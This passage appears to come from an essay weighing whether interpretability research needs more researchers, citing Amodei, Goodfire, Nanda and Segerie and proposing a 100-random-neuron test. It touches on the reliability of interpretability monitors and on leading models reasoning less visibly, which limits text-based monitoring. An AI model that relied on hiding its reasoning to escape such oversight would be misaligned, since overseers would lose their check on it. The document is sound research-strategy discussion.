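Amodei wanted the field to grow quickly. He argued that the first results on circuits in language models had opened many directions that people could pursue in parallel, which amounts to saying that λ was high. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more, and warned that Anthropic would otherwise use interpretability to win customers. His goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027. But weeks before that year began, Anthropic's own team didn't consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic had given interpretability money and priority, so those alone had not been enough.

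Goodfire takes a similar view in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. It guesses that fewer than 150 people were working on interpretability full time, and points out that computer vision and language processing went from academic curiosities to world-changing technologies within a few years of being scaled up. It also expects methods that improve with computing power to do better than manual analysis, and reports promising results from its own research agents. It admits that success isn't guaranteed. The comparison with computer vision is of limited help because interpretability has no equivalent of the shared benchmarks that let thousands of people work on vision at once by showing which methods were better.

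Nanda told Wiblin that he had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in mechanistic interpretability to seeing a "high chance of medium big deal". He also thought that the field was probably too popular compared with other work on AI alignment, although it still needed people. These views are compatible because, in the estimate for problems of unknown difficulty, the value of the next researcher-year falls as past effort accumulates. If two problems are equally important and have the same ratio between the ceiling and past effort, the next researcher-year is worth ten times as much on a problem with 100 researcher-years behind it as on one with 1,000.

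Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, made a much stronger case against expansion in 2023. He argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability and that most of them could reduce AI risks more in other ways, especially by helping governments and companies coordinate. In his view, even perfect interpretability wouldn't prevent people from misusing AI, and it could give developers a false sense of control or help them build more powerful systems. For example, he noted that a technique for reading a model's intermediate layers resembled one that engineers used to make models run faster.

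One critic of Segerie's essay defended basic research by arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, but agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Others argued that interpretability is one of the few subjects in which beginners can do useful work, and that it teaches skills they can use elsewhere. If so, some of the apparent excess of effort is training for the rest of AI safety. Segerie later became more optimistic about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still thought his argument about priorities was sound. Sparse autoencoders then gave disappointing results on many practical tasks.

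One of Segerie's alternatives has also become less attractive. He expected the first AI systems with human-level abilities to write down much of their reasoning in English, so that people could monitor the text instead of the network. He gave this approach about a 60% chance of being workable. It proved useful, but by late 2026 the leading models were solving more problems without visible reasoning. That makes monitoring a model's internals more valuable, though it doesn't make fully explaining the model any easier.

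One commenter on Segerie's essay complained that researchers mostly explain parts of a model they picked because they looked promising, and that even these explanations perform badly. The commenter would be much more hopeful if people could explain randomly chosen parts reasonably well, even if it took an enormous amount of work. A team could test whether labour is what the field lacks by trying this on 100 random neurons from a modern language model. If each neuron took as long to explain as a curve detector did, the test would take 2.5 to 10 researcher-years and cost at most about $4.4 million in salaries. Success would give funders a good reason to pay for a much larger workforce, whereas failure would suggest that the field needs a better method first.
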